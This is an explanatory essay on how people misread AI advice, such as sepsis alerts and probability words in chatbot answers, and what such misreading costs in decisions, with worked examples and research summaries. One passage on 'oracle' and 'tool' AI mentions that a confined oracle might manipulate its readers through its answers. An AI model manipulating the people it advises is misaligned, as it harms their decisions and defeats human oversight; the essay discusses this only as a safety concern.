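# How people misread AI advice, and what misreading does to outcomes

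## How advice differs from a decision, and where misreading enters

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. Hospital software scores patients by their risk of infection, court software estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and chatbots answer questions about rashes or pensions. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 research review by Baines, Dalal and colleagues, defines advice as communication about a future action, with a real or apparent intent to guide the person who will take it. The review distinguishes advisory AI from AI that acts alone and from AI that acts unless a human overseer stops it. An advisory system, in this sense, is any AI system whose output is a recommendation, score, forecast or answer that a person may follow or not.

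People have to work out what advice means before they can follow or reject it. They can get the meaning wrong even when the software works as intended and they read the advice carefully and in good faith. This step is easy to overlook because it takes no effort in ordinary conversation.

### From estimate to outcome

Take a clinician on a hospital ward whose screen shows the words "high risk" beside a patient's name. The risk is of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. Six links connect the software to what happens to the patient:

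1. The system computes an estimate, a number, from the patient's record.
2. The screen turns the number into a message, here two words long.
3. The clinician arrives at an understanding of the message. She might take it to mean "this patient probably has sepsis", or "this patient is in more danger than the one in the next bed", or just "somebody should go and look".
4. She gives that understanding some weight against what she has seen at the bedside.
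5. She acts: she starts antibiotics, orders a test, or does nothing.
6. The patient recovers or does not, for reasons of which the advice is only one.

Errors at the third link can be large. Hundreds of US hospitals use a model of this kind, the Epic Sepsis Model, now in its second version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that only 14.5% of alerts at a threshold of 25 were correct, so about six in seven flagged patients never developed sepsis. A clinician who takes "high risk" to mean "probably has sepsis" therefore overestimates the chance of sepsis more than threefold. "High risk" is still accurate, because a flagged patient is much more likely to develop sepsis than the average patient on the ward.

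The model's headline accuracy can mislead in the same way. The evaluation put it at 0.86, which means that if one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not are picked at random, the model gives the first a higher score 86% of the time. This figure measures how well the model ranks patients, not the chance that an alert is right, and for a rare condition the two numbers can differ greatly.

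### Probability, updating and the point at which to act

Advice would be easier to read if it came as a calibrated probability, meaning one that matches actual frequencies. Of all the patients given a 15% risk, for example, about 15 in 100 would develop sepsis. The label "high risk" gives no probability, so the clinician has to supply one, whether or not she notices.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and that the alert fires for 16 of those 20 and for 98 of the other 980. A patient's chance of sepsis is 2% before the alert and 16 out of 114, or 14%, after it. The clinician should therefore raise her estimate substantially but still consider sepsis unlikely. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence. An alert is eight times as likely for a patient with sepsis (80%) as for a patient without it (10%), so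 it multiplies the odds of sepsis by eight, from 1:49 to 8:49.

That 14% is right for a patient she knows nothing else about. If her own examination had already led her to estimate a 30% chance, the same alert would raise it to 77%, provided the alert drew on evidence independent of her examination. Often it adds less, because the software may be responding to the same fever that worried her, in which case moving to 77% would count the fever twice.

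People do not seem to follow this recipe when the advice arrives without numbers. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment that collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after an AI recommendation, and found patterns that models based on Bayes-style multiplication did not capture. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the unseen process that produces the advice.) The paper also raises the possibility that telling people the system's overall accuracy would not be enough to fix this.

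A probability does not settle what to do, either. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, use a simple treat-or-not model in which treatment brings a gain if it works and a loss if it fails, and leaving the patient alone counts as zero. Call the gain b and the size of the loss c. Treating is worthwhile when the probability p of success satisfies

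p > c / (b + c).

A misread probability changes the decision only when it falls on the other side of the treatment threshold from the correct one. If treating a patient with sepsis gains nine units and treating a patient without it loses one, the threshold is a 10% chance of sepsis. A clinician who correctly puts the chance at 14.5% should treat, and a colleague who misreads it as 60% will treat too. If the gain is only four units, the threshold rises to 20%, so the clinician should hold off, but her colleague will still treat.

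The payoff lost in this way is the misreading loss, and it can be larger than the whole gain the advice could have brought. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) and *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) both describe conditions under which a person does worse with AI advice than without it.

### Why "it only advises" sounds safe

Some writers have argued for years that an AI that only advises would be safer than one that acts. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "oracle" to a superintelligent system that can only answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and found difficulties even with a system this limited. In the same year, the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky argued for "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. His example was Google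 Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can then use or ignore. An "agent" would make the same calculation and then act on the result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that offers explanations and probabilities and pursues no goals.

Much of the argument over these proposals has been about whether the machine would try to mislead people. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers, and might use them to manipulate whoever reads them. Karnofsky thought a tool would have no reason to trick anyone, though he allowed that it might misinterpret a question. Users can also misinterpret the answer, even when the software is honest. Karnofsky's tool has to summarise its calculation "in a user-friendly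 manner", and the outcome depends heavily on how well it does so.

Having a human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person understands the advice and is able to reject it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that relying on a human as the last line of defence assumes that humans can correct the AI's failures, but that in experiments they often cannot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Misunderstanding the advice can also keep a person from rejecting it. A clinician who takes "high risk" to mean "probably has sepsis" has no reason to override the alert, even with full authority to do so.

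Regulators also rely on the reader to interpret advice correctly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for high-risk systems to be supplied in a form that lets human overseers interpret the output correctly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) which software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions meets that condition, because clinicians would not have time for the review.

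### What counts as misreading

People misread an AI system's output when they take it to mean something other than what the designers built the system to convey, or something the system's track record doesn't support. There are three kinds of misreading, and all three could happen on the same hospital ward.

A newly qualified doctor assumes that "high risk" means "more likely than not". Her misreading is accidental, because she has no stake in the answer and would make the same mistake about any patient. Her colleague, at the end of a long shift, wants to send the patient home. He recalls the past week's false alarms and concludes that the alert means nothing. He may sincerely believe this, but his misreading is self-serving, because he would have read the words differently if he had wanted to keep the patient in. A consultant knows the figure is one in seven but wants the last intensive-care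 bed for this patient, so he writes in the notes that the system "identified sepsis". This misreading is deliberate, since he understood the alert and misstated it only to influence others. The notes alone may not show which kind of misreading occurred.

Several other failures look like misreading but happen at a different step. If a missing laboratory value makes the software score a patient wrongly, the error is in the estimate, and the clinician may have read the message correctly. A false alarm doesn't necessarily mean the estimate was wrong. When six in seven alerts are false, an alert for a patient who stays well is not evidence that the software malfunctioned or that anyone misunderstood it.

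Distrust comes after the reading step. A surgeon may know that the alert means one in seven and still discount it because she thinks her patient's operation yesterday explains the abnormal results. She could be wrong about that, but she has understood the advice and disputes how much it should count.

Over-reliance (following advice one should have rejected) and under-reliance (rejecting advice one should have followed) are behaviours. Schoeffer and colleagues define reliance as adhering to or overriding a recommendation, and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. In their example, seven of ten yes-or-no recommendations are correct. Someone who follows all ten makes seven correct decisions. Someone who follows only seven could make ten correct decisions by overriding exactly the three wrong recommendations, or as few as four by following all three wrong ones and overriding three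 correct ones. How often people follow advice is therefore weak evidence of whether they understood it.

Misreading is one of several causes of over-reliance. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system, and expects it to increase when time is short. A clinician in a hurry can know the one-in-seven figure and still follow the system's suggestion. An audit that judges each decision by its outcome can also mistake reasonable reliance for over-reliance. With a 10% threshold, treating every flagged patient is the right policy on the evidence, even though most of them turn out not to have sepsis.

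An AI system can also misinterpret the user's request. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI that may misinterpret the set of options before it recommends one. In the paper's example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarization in the economics literature, but the AI interprets "economics literature" too broadly and recommends a paper from a political science journal. The user cannot observe how the AI interpreted her request, so if she assumes that it answered the question she asked, she misreads the answer too.

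### Two hard cases for the definition

The definition depends on what the designers meant and what the record supports, but sometimes the designers meant nothing very precise. "High risk" may be the label that a committee chose for scores above 25. Cheng and colleagues face a similar problem, because natural language is ambiguous enough that they cannot directly observe how well a perfectly rational reader would do with a given message. Their own example treats "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" as two descriptions of identical data, but a patient can fail to improve without suffering an adverse effect. A physician who reacts differently to the two sentences may therefore be reading both correctly.

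Where the intended meaning of advice is vague or conflicts with experience, the system's track record is a better standard for judging how someone read it. A reader can properly take "high risk" to mean whatever has happened to similar patients when this system showed those words. If a system prints "70%" for events that happen 40% of the time, the fault starts in the estimate, but a reader who believes the figure has still concluded more than the track record supports. Misreading in this sense does not imply blame, because even a careful clinician can misread an alert if the hospital never told staff how often it is right.

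A model's track record depends on how its predictions are counted and where it is used. The sepsis model recalculates its score during a patient's stay, and when the evaluation counted each prediction separately instead of each stay, the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-stay figure is more relevant to deciding whether to watch a patient more closely throughout the stay, and the per-prediction figure to deciding whether to start treatment immediately. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, found large differences between institutions and advises hospitals to check the model on their own patients. The same alert can therefore justify different beliefs at different hospitals. If a hospital hasn't checked the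 model, the record supports only a wide range of beliefs about what an alert means there, so a confident reading isn't justified.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, pose the other difficulty. A listener can ask a human adviser what they meant, but a language model may have no stable intention to ask about, and a single response can contain two conflicting answers. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) examines this in tests of models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The programs that read the responses sometimes extract an answer other than the one the response commits to. The accuracy they measure equals the true accuracy plus a reader's bias, which is the rate at which they credit wrong answers minus the rate at which they miss right ones. A model can therefore appear to improve because its answers became easier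 to extract. The study uses human judges and leaves a response unresolved when the answer it commits to stays unclear.

A reader can judge an answer by how often similar answers to similar questions have turned out to be right. This requires no theory of what went on inside the model. Such a track record can be checked for drug doses and tax deadlines, but mostly not for questions like "should I leave my husband?" *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) uses "oracle" more loosely than Bostrom did, to describe relying on a chatbot to settle subjective personal questions. In its preregistered experiment, participants sent more messages of this kind to an AI than to a partner they believed to be human, and those who described AI in warmer terms sent more of them. A reply to such a question may contain sensible considerations that the user can weigh on their merits, but she misreads it if she takes it as a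 finding about what will make her happy, because no track record exists that could support it.

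## What misreading costs when the adviser is honest

Advice can leave a person worse off even when the adviser has nothing to gain by misleading her. Suppose an advisory system has no aims of its own and its words at least roughly reflect its estimate. A person who misunderstands it may end up much worse off or no worse off, and decision theory offers a way to tell which. Systems that choose their words for effect raise further problems, discussed later.

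### Three payoffs for one decision

Cheng and colleagues compare what three decision-makers would earn on average. One has no advice and acts on what she already knows. Another is the rational reader, who also has the AI's information and uses it perfectly. The last is the actual person, who reads the AI's message and acts on whatever she takes it to mean. The misreading loss is the rational reader's payoff minus the actual person's, and it comes straight out of the value of the advice:

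benefit received = benefit available − misreading loss.

The benefit available is the rational reader's payoff minus the payoff without advice. In this framework it is never negative, since a rational reader can ignore information that does not help, but the benefit received can be negative.

Suppose a treatment gains 3 units if it works and loses 7 if it fails. If it works with probability p, its expected gain is 3p − 7(1 − p), or 10p − 7, so it is worth giving only when p is above 0.7. A patient's true chance is 0.6, and the system writes that the treatment is "very likely" to work. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled earlier studies of the numbers people attach to such phrases and found an average of 0.85 for "very likely". A reader who takes the phrase to mean 0.85 expects to gain 1.5 by treating, so she treats and loses 1.0 on average. The rational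 reader knows that this system's "very likely" comes true six times in ten, so she withholds the treatment and gets 0. The misreading loss is the difference between the two results, 1.0.

Now suppose the true chance is 0.75. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 0.85 is still off by ten percentage points, but she loses nothing because she correctly decides to treat. If the system had written "somewhat likely", which people take to mean about 0.59, she would have withheld a treatment worth 0.5 on average.

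When a misreading does move the reader's estimate across the threshold, the loss is ten times the distance between the true probability and 0.7, regardless of how badly she misunderstood. Someone who hears "somewhat likely" as 0.59 and someone who hears it as 0.10 both lose 0.5. A survey of what people think a message means can therefore reveal large misunderstandings that harm nobody and small ones that change every decision near the threshold.

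Real people may not have so sharp a threshold. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which participants estimated the chance that a defendant would be rearrested and also predicted yes or no. No fixed rule connected the two answers. If a reader becomes gradually more inclined to treat as the probability she hears rises, then even a misreading that stays on one side of the threshold does a little harm, because it makes the wrong action somewhat more likely.

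### Losses that better reading would not recover

Vague wording causes a loss even when readers interpret it correctly. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 0.6 chance of benefiting from treatment and half have a 0.75 chance, and nobody can tell them apart without the system. The average chance is 0.675, just under the threshold for treatment, so without advice the clinic treats nobody and scores 0. If the system gave each patient's probability, a careful reader would treat only the patients at 0.75 and score an average of 0.25 across all patients. If it writes "very likely" for everyone, a reader who interprets the phrase correctly still can't tell the two groups apart, so treats nobody and scores 0. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 0.85 treats everyone and averages −0.25.

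The benchmark reader in Cheng and colleagues' framework has the information behind the words, so the whole shortfall of 0.5 would count as an effect of presentation under their measure. Half of it comes from the limits of the vocabulary, which no reader could have overcome, and the other half comes from misreading.

The gap also picks up mistakes that people make after they have understood the message. To describe how actual people depart from the rational reader, Cheng and colleagues borrow two older models. One, which the economist David Grether published in 1980, keeps Bayes' rule but attaches an exponent to each ingredient:

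odds after = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. An α below 1 means the person neglects the base rate, and a β below 1 means she under-reacts to the evidence. In the previous section's invented sepsis ward (odds of 1:49, multiplied by eight), an α of 0.5 raises her estimate of the chance of sepsis from 14% to 53% (odds of 8:7), while a β of 0.5 lowers it to about 5%.

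Which of these errors does more harm depends on the stakes. With the earlier stakes of nine units gained or one lost, the clinician who believes 53% is right to treat, despite being badly wrong about the probability, while the one who believes 5% withholds treatment and gives up 0.40 units per flagged patient. If the gain is only four units, withholding treatment is the right choice, and the clinician who believes 53% loses 0.30 units per flagged patient by treating.

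The other model is prospect theory, in which people feel losses more keenly than equal gains. In the earlier example, treatment gains 3 or loses 7. A reader who counts losses double will treat only if the probability is above 14/17, or about 82%. She leaves the patient at 75% untreated, which counts as a loss of 0.5 in the framework even though she understood the message perfectly. Her choice may not be a mistake, because a patient who dreads side effects may have different payoffs from the ones the analyst wrote down. The measured gap is therefore best taken as an upper limit on what clearer understanding could recover.

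Nobody can observe a rational reader, so Cheng and colleagues simulated one with an AI model. They prompted the model to answer medical exam questions by Bayesian reasoning and, separately, to display a list of common human biases. Both versions read analyses that eight models had written from a shared pool of claims. With GPT-5.1's wording, the rational version scored 92.3% and the biased version 91.9%. With the wording of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, they scored 80.1% and 74.0%. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to language alone, arguing that the information was the same throughout. That is doubtful, because identical information should have given the rational version roughly equal scores across the eight models, and its scores ranged from 75% to 94%. The weaker models probably dropped or garbled some of the claims. Also, because the biased version was instructed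 to be biased, its scores can show which texts would mislead a biased reader but not how many readers are biased.

The framework makes two assumptions about people. The first is that the actual reader's response depends only on what she already knew about the case and on the words in front of her. This implies that a clinician who sat through a week of false alarms would respond to "high risk" exactly as a colleague back from holiday would, which is hard to believe. The second is that the rational reader knows precisely how the AI's information relates to outcomes. No one can know that at a hospital that has never checked its software, so the benchmark there describes what the staff could have achieved with performance records they do not have.

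### How often an advised person is right

Many systems give a verdict, such as "malignant" or "benign", and no probability. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, work out how accurate a person with such an adviser will be from four quantities:

- h, the person's accuracy alone;
- a, the AI's accuracy alone;
- g, how often she accepts the AI's answer when it is right and hers is wrong;
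- w, how often she accepts it when it is wrong and hers is right.

Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, both will be right in 560, and she has no reason to change her mind. She will be right and the AI wrong in 140. If she accepts wrong advice 30% of the time, she keeps her correct answer in 98 of those. She will be wrong and the AI right in 240, and if she accepts correct advice half the time, she gains 120. In the remaining 60 cases both are wrong, and she stays wrong. The total is 778 correct answers, or 0.778. In general,

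accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − w) + (1 − h)ag.

The advice has helped her, since her accuracy alone would have been 0.7, but the AI alone would have reached 0.8. With these two accuracies the formula simplifies to 0.7 + 0.24g − 0.14w, which makes it easy to calculate the accuracy that other habits would produce.

| Accepts correct advice (g) | Accepts wrong advice (w) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.700 (the person alone) |
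| 30% | 60% | 0.688 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.778 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.780 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.800 (the AI alone) |
| 60% | 30% | 0.802 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.806 |
| 80% | 30% | 0.850 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.940 |

If she accepts correct and wrong advice at the same rate, her final accuracy lies between her unaided accuracy and the AI's, whatever that rate is. To beat both, she has to tell good advice from bad well enough that the AI errors she catches outnumber the correct answers she refuses. If she accepts 30% of the wrong advice, she catches 98 errors, so she must refuse fewer than 98 of the AI's 240 corrections, which means accepting at least about 60% of them.

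Actual acceptance rates are lower. Berger and colleagues found that, on average across ten datasets, people adopted 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 20% of the wrong advice. In the example, those rates would give an accuracy of 0.754. People distinguished a little between correct and wrong advice, but they mostly kept their first answer.

The reading step affects accuracy through g and w. Suppose an AI labels two-thirds of its answers "sure" and the rest "unsure". The sure answers are right 90% of the time and the unsure ones 60%, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A person who is right 70% of the time on both kinds should follow the AI when it is sure and her own judgment when it is not. She will then accept 75% of the correct advice and only 33% of the wrong advice, and be right 83.3% of the time, which is better than either she or the AI would do alone. If the screen shows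 the labels as two unexplained icons and she mixes them up, her accuracy drops to 66.7%, which is lower than the 70% she would get without the AI.

A person can fall short of that 83.3% by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. To separate these losses, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational reader who follows the AI exactly as often as the actual person does when the person and the AI disagree, but who chooses the best cases for doing so. In the labelled example, the person who accepts 50% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice ends at 77.8%. A rational reader with the same overall rate of acceptance would reach 79.5%. Of the 5.5 points the person loses, 3.8 come from following the AI too rarely and 1.7 from following it in the wrong cases.

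The distinction changed the interpretation of at least one experiment, in which participants answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made participants over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow it more often than they should have, but that nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the AI less would have recovered almost nothing. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than people who saw a heat map of the words behind its verdict. In these reanalyses, Guo and colleagues computed the rational reader's benchmark from the same data they used it to evaluate, which makes that reader look better than any real one could be. A more cautious calculation that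 grouped similar cases supported the same conclusions.

Both of the formula's simplifying assumptions can be challenged. The first is that people and the AI err independently, but Berger and colleagues' data suggest they don't. When the first person and the AI disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer agreed with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but avoided its error in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. With independent errors, the two figures would be about equal. Evidently some cases are hard for both people and the AI. If the share of cases that both get wrong in the worked example rises from 6% to 12%, accuracy falls from 0.778 to 0.766, and even perfect discrimination could not raise it above 0.88.

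The formula also assumes that a person never changes her answer when the AI agrees with it. In Cheng and colleagues' study, medically trained participants who began with the right answer dropped it 5.6% of the time after reading an analysis that reached the same answer. A long analysis gives the reader more to misunderstand than a verdict does, so the formula fits verdicts better.

### Advice that stops people looking further

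So far the person reads the message and acts, but a doctor can also order another test, and advice may affect whether she does. *Does AI Help or Harm?*, by Kexin Chen, Tao Lin and Jianwei Huang, models this extra step. A person starts with known probabilities for each possible state of the world, receives advice, updates by Bayes' rule, and then chooses how much more to find out before she acts. Finding out more takes effort in proportion to how much uncertainty she expects it to remove, and she weighs that effort against the quality of the decision. The paper judges the outcome by decision quality alone, because a hospital or a patient sees the decision but seldom the effort behind it.

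Nobody in this model misreads anything, yet advice can still make decisions worse. Whether it can depends on how many states there are.

With two states, such as infected or not, advice never lowers decision quality on average, because it replaces a person's own search only when it leaves them at least as sure as the search would have. For example, suppose a doctor keeps examining a patient until her estimate of the chance of infection falls to 20% or rises to 80%. If advice moves her from 50% to 60%, she keeps examining and stops at the same points as before. If it moves her to 90%, she stops at once, but she is already surer than further examination would have made her.

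That guarantee depends heavily on how the model sets the cost of information. In the model, the doctor can acquire exactly as much information as she wants, and reaching certainty costs less the closer she already is to it. Many real tests instead have a fixed cost. Suppose half of all patients have a condition, a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and a perfect test costs 0.2. Without advice, the doctor runs the test and is always right, because testing earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and guessing earns only 0.5. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, following the advice earns 0.9, so she skips the test. Her accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, even with only two states. Under one of the cost rules the model allows, the test would have cost 0.2 at even odds but only 0.072 at 90%, and she would still have run it.

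When there are three possible states, advice can lower decision quality even as measured by the model's own payoffs, because a person can become certain about one question while remaining uncertain about another. In Chen, Lin and Huang's example, a patient has a mild condition that treatment helps slightly, a condition for which treatment is harmful, or a severe condition that treatment helps a great deal. Not treating the patient has a payoff of 0. An AI tells the doctor, with perfect accuracy, whether the condition is the severe one.

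| Condition | Share of patients | Payoff if treated | Treated without advice | Treated with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% |
| Treatment harmful | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |

Without advice, the doctor investigates. She finds most of the severe cases and a good share of the mild ones, and she almost never treats anyone whom treatment would harm. The average payoff is 0.364. With advice, she treats every severe case immediately. For everyone else, the odds are now two to one that treatment would do harm. Investigating could produce at most a gain of 1 for a third of these patients, which is too little to justify the effort, so she sends them all home. The average payoff falls to 0.300, a drop of 17.6%.

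With the advice, she catches every severe case, which adds 0.043 to the average, and treats nobody who would be harmed, which adds 0.026. But she no longer treats any of the mild cases, which lowers it by 0.133. Before she had the AI, she found mild cases partly as a by-product of looking for severe ones.

The doctor herself is better off. Her investigations used to take 0.244 in effort, and her balance after subtracting effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300. Whether the advice has done harm therefore depends on whose effort counts. If the time she saves goes to other patients, the hospital may benefit overall, but a measure of decision quality for these patients alone would not include that benefit.

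Accurate advice can also do harm when the reader does not stop altogether. In another of the paper's examples, a reader sorts cases into three urgent categories and a routine one. A correct label is worth 30 for an urgent case and 5 for a routine one. Without advice, she devotes all her attention to telling the urgent categories apart. When she is advised that a case is probably routine, she labels most such cases routine and distinguishes less carefully among the urgent ones. The loss is small, about 0.6%. It cannot arise in sorting problems of this kind when every category matters equally or when there are only three categories.

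Chen, Lin and Huang prove that whenever harmful advice is possible, making an adviser steadily more informative can make decisions worse before it makes them better. In one numerical example, decision quality is 5.36 without advice, 4.42 with a moderately informative adviser and 5.72 with an adviser that reveals everything. The harm occurs when advice is good enough that people stop searching but too limited to replace the search.

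Misreading advice can even reduce a person's net payoff, which is the value of her decision minus the cost of her search. With a different measure of uncertainty and a different piece of advice, decision quality in the treatment example falls by 22.5% and the doctor's net payoff falls by 21.1%. This happens because, under this cost rule, the same investigation can become more expensive once her beliefs have moved, so she may not be able to go back to her original investigation at its original cost. The cost of a blood test doesn't depend on what the doctor believes, so this result is the least likely of the set to apply in a clinic.

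### Why easier advice can lead to worse decisions

*Does AI Help or Harm?* tests the intuitive idea that advice should be as easy to understand as possible. It adds a cost of interpretation, so the person decides how carefully to read the advice before she decides how much further to look.

The three-state treatment example shows why making advice easier to interpret can lead to a worse result. If the AI's output is very hard to interpret, the doctor ignores it, investigates for herself and achieves 0.364. She achieves only 0.300 when interpreting it is effortless, because she reads it and stops investigating. The general proof uses the fact that she can't learn more about the patient through the advice than she learns about the advice itself. So if a unit of information takes more effort to extract from the AI's output than from the patient directly, she will always go to the patient.

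Decisions may be worst when interpreting the advice takes moderate effort. In a numerical illustration with three states, decision quality is 3.71 when interpretation takes so much effort that the person ignores the advice, 3.47 when it takes none, and 3.45 when it takes a moderate amount. In the moderate case, she reads just enough to feel that she need not check, so she gets less from the advice and still doesn't search for herself. A clinician who skims a summary and closes the file may be in that position.

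Readable advice is still better than obscure advice because it leaves the person with a higher balance, and in the treatment example a better fix would be an AI that also separated the mild cases from the ones that treatment would harm. But the example does challenge the assumption that no reader can make better decisions than the rational one. Suppose one doctor understands the "not severe" message perfectly and another takes it for noise. The first stops looking and achieves a decision quality of 0.300. The second investigates as if she had received no message and achieves 0.364. Measured by decision quality, the misreading loss is −0.064, so the doctor who misunderstood made better decisions. Once her effort is counted, the loss is 0.180. Any estimate of the loss from misreading therefore has to state whether the payoff includes the effort of checking.

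Misreading can also make the problem worse. A doctor who hears "not severe" as "nothing wrong" will stop looking even when another test would have been worthwhile. The model excludes this because it assumes that readers know exactly how accurate the advice is and stop only when further searching is no longer worthwhile. Experiments suggest that advice also leads people to treat questions as settled for other reasons. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less ready to suspend judgment, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy. Money did make participants more willing to admit ignorance, with or without advice, so they were responding to the stakes, as the model predicts. They also asked for the AI's advice much less often when money was at stake. The study measured willingness to say "I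 don't know" rather than to order another test, but someone who no longer has doubts has little reason to order one.

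## Experiments on what readers think an AI message means

The earlier examples assumed what a reader takes a message to mean, and the losses calculated in them depend on that assumption. Researchers can test such assumptions by asking people, before they act, what number a phrase suggests, how likely they think an answer is to be right, or what they would conclude from an explanation. Such studies began long before AI, with words like "likely" and with weather forecasts.

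### Probability words and the chance of rain

In 1990 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled 20 studies of the numbers people attach to 52 expressions of probability. Different groups of people agreed fairly well on most of them, as Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic recount in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). The exception was "possible", which averaged 37% because some people put it near zero and others near 50%.

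Readers also give opposite words probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In the surveys pooled by Duan and colleagues, which cover 115 expressions, "likely" averages 66% and "unlikely" 20%. A doctor who writes that recovery is "likely" therefore leaves the average reader with a 34% chance of no recovery, but if she writes that a failure to recover is "unlikely", that reader puts the chance at 20%. She may well believe that the two statements mean the same thing. Mosteller and Youtz's averages for the two words also fall short of 100%, by 15 points.

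Percentages avoid this problem, but readers can know the number and still misunderstand what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. Forecasters mean that it rains on three in ten days with similar conditions. New York was the only city where most people gave that answer. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by rain over 30% of the area.

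AI messages can leave it unclear what a percentage refers to. A clinician who hears that about 15% of sepsis alerts are correct has to guess whether the figure is based on hospital stays or single predictions.

### What models mean by the same words

Language models learned words such as "likely" from human writing, but they may attach different numbers to them. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stands for, ten times per expression, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give the others higher probabilities. The widest difference was for "possible", at 51% against 37%. For "likely" and "unlikely", the models were about five points higher on average.

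If a model uses words with these meanings, its readers will infer probabilities lower than the model's estimates. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will be more reassured than the estimate warrants, and one who reads that recovery is "unlikely" will be more pessimistic. The mismatch was about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones, though the statistical evidence for that difference was borderline.

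A model might, however, define a word one way and use it another. To check, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Four small models were off by more than 25 points, the average error of a program that always answers "50". The larger models therefore seem to use these words consistently, so a reader could in principle learn their meanings, but the smallest models may use them too inconsistently for that.

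Readers would, however, infer too high a number if models chose words as they did in one test. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models a list of 100 risk estimates for an event, such as a flood or a drug reaction. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The researchers compared the choices with the ranges that experts assign to these phrases, and found that all nine models tended to overstate the likelihood. GPT-5.4's tendency was negligible, and its phrases were off by 8 percentage points on average. Seven of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points.

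The two results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the models in the word-choice test were small, and small models also did badly at converting a number to a word and back. GPT-5.4 did well in both tests. But a model that follows the experts' scale can still mislead a lay reader. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scale Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used, reserves "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%, while people take it to mean about 85%. Neither study showed a model's sentences to readers, so the direction of the mismatch is a prediction from older surveys.

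A word also has a track record, which is how often the model is right when it uses the word. Duan and colleagues tried to estimate this for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They had it answer questions using expressions of uncertainty, then searched for the value of each expression that best predicted whether the answers containing it were correct. The table compares some of their values for a set of science questions with what people take the expressions to mean.

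| Expression | What people hear | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | A typical reader would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 | slightly too doubtful |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 | too confident |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 | far too confident |
| sure | 0.83 | 0.84 | about right |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 | far too confident |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 | slightly too doubtful |
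| can | 0.57 | 0.36 | too confident |

Taken literally, the table means that GPT-4o was never right when it wrote "likely", which is hard to believe. The eleven values that Duan and colleagues list for GPT-4o are all whole multiples of 1/31 and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that somebody rescaled them from a narrower range. If so, the values can be used to rank the expressions but not as probabilities, and the last column is unreliable.

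GPT-4o's answers were more often correct when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "very likely", although people take "very likely" as the stronger sign of a correct answer. GPT-4o chose these expressions from a list in its instructions, so even this ranking may not hold for the hedges it writes unprompted.

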